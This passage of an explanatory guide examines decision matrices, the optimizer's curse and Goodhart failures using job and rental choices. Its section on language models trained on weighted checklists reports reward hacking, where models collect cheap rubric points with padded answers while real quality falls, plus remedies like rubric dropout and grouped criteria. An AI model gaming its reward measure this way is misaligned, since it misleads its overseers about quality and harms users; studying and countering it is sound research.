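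A fresh estimate of the winner avoids the need for a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that if someone chooses with one set of estimates and then predicts the result with an independent second set, the prediction is right on average, because the errors in the second set didn't affect the choice. After picking Job A, the person could score it again using only a conversation with a former employee they hadn't spoken to before. However, any information they save for this second score can't help them choose.

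Asking several people also reduces noise, but only the part that they don't share. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the formula for the variance (the squared standard deviation) of an average of k judgements:

variance of the average = variance of one judgement × [r + (1 − r) ÷ k],

where r is the correlation between the errors. Four friends with unrelated errors cut the standard deviation in half. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because all four heard about the firm from the same recruiter, they cut it only by about a fifth, and no number of extra friends could cut it by more than 29%.

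An error that is the same for every job doesn't change the ranking. If interviews make every team seem half a point better than it is, and the team has a weight of 0.2, every total rises by 0.1 and the same job wins. That job will still be 0.1 worse than the person expected, and comparing the offers won't reveal the error.

### Goodhart's curse

The optimizer's curse is what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart. When it is the only problem, a higher measure still suggests a higher true value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves this for a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent noise, if the true reward follows a bell curve and the noise either does too or stays within fixed limits. Raising the proxy raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances, so the true reward keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy.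 The true reward may not keep rising if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are fairly common. In the paper's experiments on language models, the true reward eventually fell, so noise can't have been the only problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law "Goodhart's curse". His point is that searching for the highest value of a measure seeks out every place where the measure is too generous, whatever the reason. A total can be too generous in two ways:

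total − true value = (total − accurate total) + (accurate total − true value).

The accurate total is what the same criteria and weights would give if the person knew every score exactly. The first bracket contains the errors in the scores, which shrinkage corrects for. The second contains errors in the measure itself, such as a missing criterion, a wrong weight, or a sum that lets high pay make up for unbearable work.

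Shrinkage doesn't correct the second bracket. Suppose the person has forgotten free weekends, which would favour Job B by 0.2, and then spends a month at each job and learns every listed score exactly. With no noise left, the share kept is 1, and the formula still puts Job A ahead by 3.6 to 3.5. Job B is better, but the careful scoring has made the person more confident in Job A. Yudkowsky has the same worry about AI systems. A system that is unsure about its stated goal may act cautiously, but as it learns more it becomes sure of that goal, even though the goal still differs from what people want.

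The person could treat the measure's errors as extra noise and shrink the totals further. That would sensibly lower their expectations, but if the noise is the same for every option, the ranking wouldn't change. It also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the totals, which may well be false. For example, if firms pay more because they expect people to work weekends, a matrix that omits weekend work will overrate the highest-paying job most.

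A matrix that has ranked past choices correctly can still give the winner too high a score. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a prediction model that is accurate on historical data because its errors lie in a rare region. An optimiser then picks options from that region because the predictions there are too high. Similarly, a matrix might rank all of someone's earlier jobs correctly if none involved weekend work, and then wrongly put the first job that does at the top.

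Averaging over several sets of weights to allow for uncertainty about one's priorities doesn't help much either, because the average of several weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, with the average weights. If every set leaves out weekends, for example, the average does too. Demski argues more generally that a mixture of slightly wrong measures is probably slightly wrong as well.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes contains no uncertainty, so it shows the second kind of error without the first. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small version that starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 6. Someone who can measure only happiness raises it to about 4.25 by giving up all the beauty, so the total falls to about 4.25. Shrinkage would not help, because the measurements contain no noise.

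## What happens when options are searched for or shaped to fit the score

Scoring 300 job adverts and pursuing only the best puts much more optimisation pressure on the total than ranking three existing offers. If totals follow a bell curve, the best of three options is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 300 is about 2.9 above it. An option with a total that high has an unusual combination of scores, and the person has probably never had a job or flat like it.

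Employers, landlords and people writing dating profiles can also shape their listings to score well, because they know roughly what their readers want. Noise inflates the winner's total in all these situations. Searching a long list adds extremal errors, changing an option to improve its score adds causal ones, and listings that other people have shaped add adversarial ones.

### Searching hundreds of listings

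*Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post where Garrabrant first set out the four types of failure, illustrates the extremal type with Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk.

The post also gives an abstract example that can be applied to jobs. Suppose good employers tend to offer both better pay and better hours, so the two scores rise together across most jobs. But no employer can offer everything, and the squares of a job's two scores can add up to at most 25. A job could just about score 3.5 on both, or 5 on pay and 0 on hours. Someone who picks the best-paid of ten adverts will probably get decent hours too. If they keep searching for higher pay for long enough, they will find a job close to 5 and 0. Pay and hours still rise together across most jobs, but near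 the limit the trade-off between them matters more. If the person values the two equally, that job is worth about 5 in total, while the balanced one is worth 7.

Adding hours to the matrix fixes this example, but the same thing can happen with anything the matrix leaves out. When noise is the only problem, the option with the highest total is still the best bet. When extremal errors are likely, Garrabrant advises choosing an option with a high score, but not one so high that it is unlike the cases where the measure has been shown to work. A salary slightly above the usual range is probably good news, but if it is 50% above every similar advert, the person should find out why before giving it a 5.

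### Changing an option to raise its score

Causal failures can't happen to someone who only chooses between options, because choosing a job doesn't change it. They begin when the person negotiates.

Suppose they can't tell how interesting the work at Job A would be, so they judge it by whether the contract includes a research budget, which always went with interesting work in their earlier jobs. They ask Job A's manager for a budget, and the manager agrees. They raise the interest score from 2 to 4, which takes Job A's total from 3.6 to 4.2. But their earlier managers had provided both the budgets and the interesting work because they cared about new ideas. Job A's manager added the budget to close the deal, and the work is the same as before.

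Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, because somebody changes the measure directly without changing what it is meant to reflect. They also describe cases where somebody changes something that lies between the goal and the measure. For example, interesting work makes people stay, so a job seeker might use low staff turnover as a sign of it. If a firm pays people bonuses to stay, turnover falls, and low turnover is no longer a good sign of interesting work.

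The person can still negotiate. A higher salary is worth having however they get it, so a negotiated raise deserves its full score. They only need to be careful with criteria that stand in for something else, and check whether improving the score this way would also improve what the criterion stands for.

### Listings that other people have shaped

Manheim and Garrabrant describe an adversarial failure in which another party exploits the way the chooser selects. Suppose a letting agent has four flats. Two are worth 3.3 to a renter and pay the agent a small commission. The other two are worth 3.0 and pay a large one. Flattering photographs add 0.5 to the total that renters give a flat. If the agent used them at random, they would only add noise, but the agent uses them on the two high-commission flats and raises those totals to 3.5. Every renter who takes the highest total then gets a worse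 flat, and the agent benefits from the photographs only because renters choose by score.

Rental scams are a more extreme case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns in *Rental scams hit home with $65 million in reported losses* (2025) that whatever a renter's must-haves are, there is a fake listing that "checks all the boxes". Scammers often copy a real advert, change the contact details and post it on another site, or invent a flat with attractive photographs and a rent below the market rate. Between January 2020 and June 2025, people reported nearly 65,000 rental scams to the FTC, with a median loss of $1,000. The true number is probably much higher, since most fraud victims never complain to a government agency.

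Ranking flats by total score moves fake listings written to appeal to renters to the top. Suppose 300 real flats have totals averaging 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best of them will probably score a little over 4.1. If three fakes promise low rent, pets and a short commute and score 4.6 each, they make up 1% of the list but take the first three places. A matrix that captures what renters want more accurately will put these fakes at the top more reliably, because they are written to match what renters want.

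Extremal and adversarial failures tend to occur together, because planting a few extreme listings is easier than distorting the whole market. Newsday reports that people looking for a Long Island apartment under $1,500 might be more likely to find listings that are misleading or scams. A lower rent is better across most of the market, but below some level it starts to suggest that the listing is fake.

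Garrabrant suggests keeping the measure secret from ordinary adversaries. A job seeker would not tell a recruiter how heavily pay counts, and a renter would not post an advert listing every must-have. The FTC recommends searching for a rental's address online to see whether the same property appears with another price or contact, and comparing the rent with others nearby. Both checks use information that whoever wrote the listing doesn't control.

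### When harder selection is useless and when it does harm

Whether it helps to search for ever higher totals depends mostly on how often very large errors occur. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) again treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. They examine how the goal changes as someone accepts only options with higher and higher measures.

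For example, suppose someone estimates what each job is worth in dollars a year by adding the value they place on the location, team and so on to the salary. Half of the jobs on a site are really worth $70,000 and half $80,000, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of $5,000. The table shows how many of the jobs above a given estimate are really worth $80,000.

| Estimate of at least | Bell-curve errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors | Power-law errors for the worse jobs only |
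|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$80,000** | 96% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
| **$90,000** | 99.9% | 88% | 85% | 66% |
| **$100,000** | almost 100% | 88% | 73% | under 1% |
| **$120,000** | almost 100% | 88% | 64% | almost 0% |

In the exponential and power-law columns, errors can only raise estimates, as exaggerated adverts do. In the last column, the better jobs have bell-curve errors.

A $70,000 job needs an error $10,000 larger than an $80,000 job does to clear any of these bars. When errors follow a bell curve, that extra $10,000 becomes less likely as the bar rises, so stricter selection keeps helping. The $80,000 job is 22 times as likely as the $70,000 job to clear $80,000 and about 700 times as likely to clear $90,000.

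With exponential errors, each extra $10,000 makes an error about 7 times as rare, whatever its size. A better job is therefore about 7 times as likely as a worse one to clear any of the bars, and raising the bar doesn't help. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless but harmless.

A power law makes huge errors fairly common. Here, doubling the size of an error makes it about 6 times as rare, whether it grows from $10,000 to $20,000 or from $100,000 to $200,000. Once estimates are tens of thousands of dollars too high, an extra $10,000 hardly matters, so the bar stops separating better jobs from worse ones. This is the strong form, in which further selection does harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that among options that clear a very high bar, the worse ones tend to have higher measures. In the example, the jobs that clear $120,000 have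 an average estimate of about $153,000 if they are worth $70,000, and about $147,000 if they are worth $80,000.

The harm in that case is limited. The share of better jobs peaks at a moderate bar, then falls back towards 50%, the result of picking at random, as the bar rises. Even a very picky person does no worse than someone who didn't look at the estimates.

Results can be much worse when the worst options have the largest errors, as in the last column of the table. Nearly every job with an estimate over $100,000 is then bad, and picking at random would be far better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in such a setting the goal can fall without limit as selection gets stricter, even if the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. Fake flats fit this pattern, since someone listing a flat that doesn't exist can claim anything about it.

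If the true values have thicker tails than the errors, the problem disappears, and the measure is an excellent guide among the very highest-scoring options. That may hold for start-ups or charities, where a few are worth many times the typical one. Jobs and flats in one person's price range probably differ less in value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. The share of options that someone keeps should be no smaller than

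√(1 ÷ correlation² − 1),

where the correlation is between the measure and the goal across all the options. A correlation of 0.9 justifies keeping about the top half and no fewer. Picking one of three offers means keeping 33%, which needs a correlation of about 0.95, and picking one of 300 needs one above 0.99999. No matrix will ever reach that. But the rule can be far too strict. In one of their cases, where both the goal and the errors followed power laws, harm set in only when someone selected about one option in four million.

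These results mostly assume that the error has nothing to do with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, then harder selection always raises the goal, whatever the link between them. They call this case benign, because the measure gets less informative among the top options while the options keep improving. For very high bars, the goal rises with each extra point of the measure by

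(variance of the goal + covariance) ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the error + 2 × covariance),

where the covariance is between the goal and the error. With no covariance, this is the share kept in the shrinkage formula. The condition about the variances matters. If the goal has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and the covariance is −1.5, meaning that bad options tend to be overrated, each extra point brings a loss of 0.25. Harm is therefore possible without any thick tails if the errors are large enough and favour the wrong options.

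*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which is about limits on optimisation by general-purpose AI, describes the same progression from useless to harmful as the error tails get heavier. Nobody seems to have measured the tails for job adverts or flats, and Majka and El-Mhamdi identify the lack of such measurements as a research gap.

The 1-to-5 scales offer some protection against exaggerated adverts. If $90,000 already scores 5, an advert that claims $300,000 also scores 5, so that figure can't decide the result by itself. A total in raw dollars has no such limit. The scales don't help when an advert exaggerates on every criterion.

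### Language models trained on a weighted checklist

The closest controlled evidence on optimising a decision matrix comes from training language models. For questions with no single right answer, such as medical advice, developers write a checklist of criteria with weights, known as a rubric. The model writes several answers to each question, and a second model marks which criteria each answer meets. The training signal, or reward, is

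reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

This is the decision matrix formula with scores of 1 and 0. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, over hundreds of repeated steps. Because the process combines search with reshaping, it optimizes a weighted sum far harder than a person could.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions. They compared a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and used three leading models as independent judges. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met but all three judges rejected.

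With the weak checker, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. In about a third of the errors, the checker gave full credit to an answer that met only some parts of a criterion, as if a job seeker gave full marks for "flexible hours and remote work" to a firm that offers only flexible hours. In others, it assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a mention of the general topic. With the strong checker, the rejected share was between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

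A more accurate checker solved only part of the problem, though. On the medical questions, the three judges compared answers from the original model and the model trained with the strong checker. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

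Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that about 90% of the checklists' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and under 9% for avoiding something. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, and that their judges are also language models. They trained each version only once, although larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern with the weak checker.

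Job seekers' criteria have the same slant. A list with pay, interesting work, good colleagues and a short commute leaves out bad managers and unpaid overtime.

An experiment by Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, supports this diagnosis. They split each answer into sentences and measured what share of them were both correct and needed. They then combined this share, called precision, with the checklist score, using a harmonic mean. In its simplest form that is

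reward = 2 × precision × checklist score ÷ (precision + checklist score).

An answer with a checklist score of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 gets a combined reward of 0.45, where a plain average would give it 0.6. After ordinary checklist training, the model's answers to medical questions beat the original model's only 10.6% of the time. With the combined reward, they beat the original model's 68.0% of the time, covered about as much of the checklist and were much shorter.

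### Why training collects the cheap criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on the adding. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical checklists and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practising doctors wrote and that the training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' two criteria, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in text.

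A weighted sum gives a criterion the same points however hard it is to meet. Correctly judging how urgent a case is and reminding the patient to drink water may each be worth one point, but the model can nearly always manage the reminder, so training on the score pushes it towards the easier criteria.

The researchers could see this before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. Neither change was larger than noise, since a paraphrase with the same meaning moved the reward by about 1 point. An answer could therefore leave out its most important advice, name one more medical item and still score higher.

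Someone who writes job adverts has a similar incentive. Adding "great team" and "varied work" to an advert is easier than giving people a varied week, and a reader who scores the advert gives the job the same points either way.

### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric, a method from the same paper, keeps the criteria but changes how they combine. It sorts each checklist into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all the criteria in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

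Suppose a model is rewarded on two criteria, each with a weight of 0.2. It gets the urgency right 20% of the time and includes the reminder to drink water 50% of the time. If the criteria are scored separately and added, always including the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. If they are grouped, so that the model earns 0.4 only when it meets both, always including the reminder adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04. Once the model always includes the reminder, getting the urgency right 70% of the time instead of 20% adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, twice as much as when the criteria are scored separately.

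The table shows the results for several versions of the reward, averaged over three training runs each.

| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model** | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| **Weighted sum** | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| **Weighted sum, shorter answers** | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| **Weighted sum, different weights** | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| **Same criteria in groups that must hold together** | 33.8 | 34.9 |
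| **Same criteria, one overall score** | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| **ProRubric** | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Changing the weights didn't help, and neither did limiting answers to half the length. Grouping the criteria without rewording them did help, as did asking the judge to read the whole checklist and then give one overall score. So the content of the checklist is not the only cause of the collapse.

But ProRubric recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points that appropriateness lost, so appropriateness is still far below the untrained model's level. The researchers think this is because the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total. That seems right, but the checklists may also lack important criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues argue. The untrained model wasn't ideal either, since its cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria.

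Training on a weighted sum also doesn't always do harm. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but the same kind of training raised it by 16.0 in writing. Naming an item without discussing it raised the score a lot in medicine but had no detectable effect on it in writing. The researchers say they don't fully know why writing improved.

An area with many criteria can also dominate the total. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria for general chat into five areas and found that the total kept rising during training while the score for conciseness steadily fell. The areas with the most criteria had the most weight, so the model improved there at the expense of the others. They then compared answers within each area separately and gave every area equal weight. Late in training, this raised scores over the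 ordinary sum by 5.1 points on a chat test, 3.6 and 9.0 on two science tests, and 1.9 in medicine, where the weights had been more even to start with. This is the same splitting problem that arises when choosing criteria, but much stronger because the model is trained to raise the total.

Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that when a judge gives graded scores, it may separate good from bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow margin on another, so the first counts for more in the sum. Swing weights correct for the same effect in a personal matrix.

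### Changing the checklist during training

A simpler remedy is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of the checklist at each training step so that no shortcut would raise the score every time. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes and checked them every 20 steps with the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger one (Claude Sonnet 4.6).

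Without dropout, the two judges' scores on medical questions rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness can't explain the gap, because the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

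The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full checklist** | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| **About 30% dropped** | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| **About 50% dropped** | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

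The largest late gains at any size were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Dropping 60% of the criteria worked slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them one by one, because a near-duplicate of a missing criterion still rewards the same behavior.

Dropout mainly slowed the decline and hardly changed the peak. Stopping the ordinary training at step 240 would have done about as well in medicine, but only someone with access to the stronger judge could have known when to stop. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences in medicine may be partly chance.

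Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a model's answers. In medicine this method scored 27.0, lower than doing nothing. This result and the gains Xia and colleagues got from equal weights suggest that a weighted sum holds up better under pressure when no small set of criteria dominates it.

### What carries over to a person with three offers

The collapse in the medical experiment of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't carry over to a person comparing three job offers. The training process there scored about 154,000 answers and adjusted the model after every batch. Because training kept producing new answers, they could become worse than the ones the model gave at the start. The person makes one comparison, which doesn't change the offers. At worst, a bad matrix leads them to choose the worst of three jobs that were all good enough to apply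 for.

Optimising lightly for an imperfect measure can be better than not optimising at all. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this, called Goldilocks' law. In its formal model, a sufficiently capable AI agent that maximises an imperfect goal causes a catastrophe, but one with sufficiently limited abilities improves on the present state. The model has a finite number of possible policies, and the theorem doesn't show whether choosing among three offers is light enough optimisation to help. The result fits the experiments of Yang and colleagues, in which the checklist helped for the first couple of hundred steps.

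The remedies used in training mostly don't transfer to a personal decision either. Dropping criteria at random works in training because a model learns a shortcut only after it has raised the score repeatedly. In a single choice, dropping criteria only discards information. Grouping criteria protects against a model that has learned to collect easy points. A person who fears that good pay will hide unbearable work can instead set a minimum score for the work.

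Three findings do apply:

- **Careful scoring doesn't make up for a poor list.** The strong checker applied the criteria well, and judges without the checklist still preferred the original model. Forgetting free weekends has the same effect in a personal matrix.
- **Mentions are cheap.** If the score for interest comes from the advert or the interview, it may measure how well the employer describes the work. This is another reason to ask the team what they did last week.
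- **A judge without the list can notice what the list misses.** A friend who hears about the three jobs, but never sees the table, can play that part.

The three offers may also be what remains of a long search, in which the person scored 300 adverts and applied to the top 20. In that case, the adverts' errors and exaggerations have already affected which jobs are on the list, so all three offers need fresh scores based only on what the person has learned since. Someone still searching can use the total to cut 300 adverts to about ten, then choose among those using evidence that didn't come from the people who wrote the adverts.

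## Testing the ranking and deciding how far to trust it

On the original scores, Job A leads Job B by 0.1. After the person curves the pay and commute scales and sets swing weights, Job B leads by 0.21. To judge how much either lead means, the person needs a sensitivity analysis, which changes the inputs within reason to see whether the winner changes. People often skip this step, according to *Some things you might want to do*, an EA Forum comment by someone whose survey research team had helped one project interpret a confusing matrix.

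### Finding the weight at which the winner changes

The simplest check moves one weight and keeps the others in the same proportions to each other. Call the weight on pay w. On the original weights, interest, colleagues and the commute share the remaining 1 − w in the ratio 3:2:1. Job A is two points ahead on pay and one on the commute, and it is two points behind on interest and one on colleagues, so

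Job A's lead = 2w − (1 − w) × (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/6) = 2w − 7/6 × (1 − w).

The lead is zero when w is 7/19, or about 0.37. The same calculation for each of the other weights gives these results:

| Criterion | Original weight | Job B wins if the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | 0.40 | below 0.37 |
| **Interest** | 0.30 | above 0.33 |
| **Colleagues** | 0.20 | above 0.27 |
| **Commute** | 0.10 | never (the jobs tie at 0) |

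Hardly anyone can tell whether pay deserves a weight of 0.40 or 0.36, so Job A's lead is too small to rely on. Dividing the lead by each weight shows how large an error in that score would erase the lead. An error of 0.25 in Job A's pay score would be enough, as would 0.33 on interest, 0.5 on colleagues or a full point on the commute.

Job B's lead is harder to overturn on the curved scales, where the weight on pay would have to rise from 0.37 to 0.45 for Job A to win. Given the swing points, a weight that high would mean the person valued the raise to $90,000 more than the extra day and a half of interesting work.

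### Equal and random weights

Recalculating the scores with equal weights shows how much of a lead comes from the weights. With a weight of 0.25 on each criterion, Jobs A and B tie at 3.5 and Job C gets 3.0, so Job A's original lead over Job B came entirely from the weights.

Moving one weight at a time can miss combinations of small changes, so the next step is to have a spreadsheet draw thousands of random sets of weights and count how often each job wins. If the weights can be anything, Jobs A and B each win half the time on the original scores, and Job C never wins. A and B win equally often because swapping the weight on pay with the weight on interest, and the weight on colleagues with the weight on the commute, turns any set that favours Job A into one that favours Job B by the same margin.

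The person probably knows more than that. If they are sure only that pay matters most on these scales, followed by interest, colleagues and the commute, they can restrict the draws to weights in that order. One way is to calculate −ln of four random numbers between 0 and 1, sort the results from largest to smallest, and divide each by their sum. Job A then wins 86% of the time.

They can also randomly draw each weight from a range around the value they chose and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The table shows how often the leading job stays ahead.

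| | Original scores and weights | Curved scales and swing weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Job A, by 0.10 | Job B, by 0.21 |
| **Weights within 0.05 of the chosen values** | 85% | over 99% |
| **Weights within 0.1 of the chosen values** | 70% | 90% |

These percentages hold the scores fixed, so they are not the chance that the leader is the better job. If the person's judgements of interest and colleagues are each off by about 0.7 of a point, adding random errors of that size leaves Job B ahead only about 72% of the time, even with the weights held constant.

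### Changing the method of combination

Changing the formula can also change the winner. On the original scores, the weighted sum puts Job A first and the geometric mean puts Job B first. A third method, which uses only each job's rank on each criterion, ties them with a weighted average rank of 1.9, ahead of Job C at 2.2. Job A, for example, ranks first on pay, third on interest, joint second on colleagues (counted as 2.5) and first on the commute, which gives 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.9.

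Kujawski's *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2003) shows how much this can matter, using the women's figure skating at the 2002 Winter Olympics. Under the official rules, the judges' marks determined only each skater's place in the short and long programmes. Her score was half her place in the short programme plus her place in the long one, and the lowest score won. Before the Russian skater Irina Slutskaya performed her long programme, the American Michelle Kwan led her teammate Sarah Hughes by 2.5 to 3.0. Slutskaya then came second in the long programme, which moved Kwan down to third and added a point to her score. Hughes and Slutskaya tied overall, and Hughes won the gold medal because she had placed higher in the long programme.

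Kujawski then added up the judges' marks instead.

| | Official points (lowest wins) | Weighted sum of marks (highest wins) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hughes** | 3.0 | 17.03 |
| **Slutskaya** | 3.0 | 17.31 |
| **Kwan** | 3.5 | 17.27 |

Adding the marks puts Slutskaya first and Hughes, the Olympic champion, last, and multiplying them gives the same order. Kujawski also tried the analytic hierarchy process, using comparisons he invented for a single imaginary judge. One version of the method put Hughes first, by 0.392 to 0.386, and another put Kwan first by a difference in the fourth decimal place. He considered the summed marks too close to separate the skaters. The gap between Slutskaya and Kwan was 0.04, while the standard deviation of the judges' totals was around 0.2.

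He points out that ordinary sensitivity analysis tests the scores and weights within one model, so it can't reveal a disagreement between models. But when methods disagree, the person shouldn't just take a vote among them. Ranking by places ignores how large the gaps are, and multiplying suits scales with a true zero. If the person has built scales with equal steps and the criteria are independent, the sum is the right method, and the other results are mainly a sign that the jobs are close.

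### When the total and intuition disagree

Suppose the total favours Job A, but the person keeps hoping to take Job C. Before overruling either the total or the feeling, they should try to name what attracts them to Job C and check whether the table includes it.

If it doesn't, they can work out how much a missing criterion would have to be worth. Job C trails Job A by 0.3, so a criterion with a weight of 0.1 would have to favour Job C by three points to close the gap, and one with a weight of 0.2 by one and a half. Perhaps they are drawn to Job C because they got on with the manager. If a good manager matters that much to them, they should add the criterion and score all three jobs on it. If it favours Job C by only half a point at a weight of 0.1, it accounts for just 0.05 of the gap, and they should look for another reason for their preference.

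Another possibility is that a weight doesn't fit the range of the offers. On the original scales and weights, one point on the interest scale is worth $11,250 a year. Someone who would gladly give up $20,000 to go from one interesting day a week to two has given interest too little weight, and correcting that puts Job B ahead.

The search may also turn up a reason the person doesn't want to act on, such as a flattering interview or a lunch in a nice restaurant. In that case they should keep the total and discount the feeling.

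Sometimes they find no reason for the feeling, and how seriously to take it then depends on their experience. In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks repeat Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. People can rely on it in a very familiar setting, where a cue reminds them of something they have learned. A nurse choosing a sixth hospital ward has far more to recognise than a graduate choosing a first job.

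### Evidence that simple scoring beats judgement

Much of the evidence for trusting a total over one's own judgement comes from studies of prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) describes how psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students who had been there for some time. The admissions committee's earlier ratings correlated only 0.19 with the faculty's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, though this figure covers just 23 students because the committee's rating scale had changed. An equally weighted sum of each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity rating correlated 0.48 with the faculty's ratings. If all these scores follow bell curves, then given two random students, the committee would rank the one the faculty rated higher first about 56% of the time,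 and the sum would do so about 66% of the time.

Dawes compares several ways of setting the weights in five studies. Regression finds the weights that fit past cases best, and the table shows how well those weights did on new cases. Dawes and a colleague drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each factor counted for or against. Before any weighting, they standardised all the measures to put them on a common scale.

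| What people predicted | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Psychosis or neurosis** | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| **Grades, judged by Illinois students** | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Grades, judged by Oregon students** | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| **Faculty ratings at Oregon** | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| **Values of ellipses in a laboratory task** | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | |

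Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and random weights did at least as well as the judge. Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four studies that compared them. Dawes says regression needs 15 to 20 cases per factor before it does better, so someone with four criteria would need to have had 60 to 80 jobs.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at choosing what information to look at but bad at combining it. They have to pick the right variables, he writes, "and then know how to add". In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each, and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' ratings of the individual features did.

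Recent hiring data support this. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared experts' judgements with random weights in three datasets covering 847 people. Random weights reliably beat the experts when every candidate was scored with the same set. In two of the three datasets, the experts did no better than weights that changed randomly from one candidate to the next. Much of a formula's advantage therefore seems to come from treating every candidate the same way.

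### Why rough weights are riskier on a shortlist

Dawes says that most reasonable sets of weights produce similar rankings. Suppose two standardised factors, X and Y, are unrelated. Doubling the weight on X gives totals that correlate 0.8 with the totals from doubling the weight on Y. But he adds that this robustness holds only when the factors are not negatively correlated. If the correlation between them is r, the correlation between the two sets of totals is

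(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r).

When r is 0.5, the correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.93, so the choice of weights hardly matters. The correlation falls to 0.5 when r is −0.5, and at −0.8 the totals are uncorrelated. At −1, the two sets of totals rank the options in opposite orders.

The job offers are an example of the last case. Jobs A, B and C score 5, 3 and 4 for pay and 2, 4 and 3 for interest, so each extra point of pay comes with one less point of interest. Counting pay double ranks the jobs A, C, B, and counting interest double ranks them B, C, A. Shortlists often have such trade-offs. Equal weights are a good choice for sorting hundreds of applicants, but with three finalists the choice of weights can determine the ranking.

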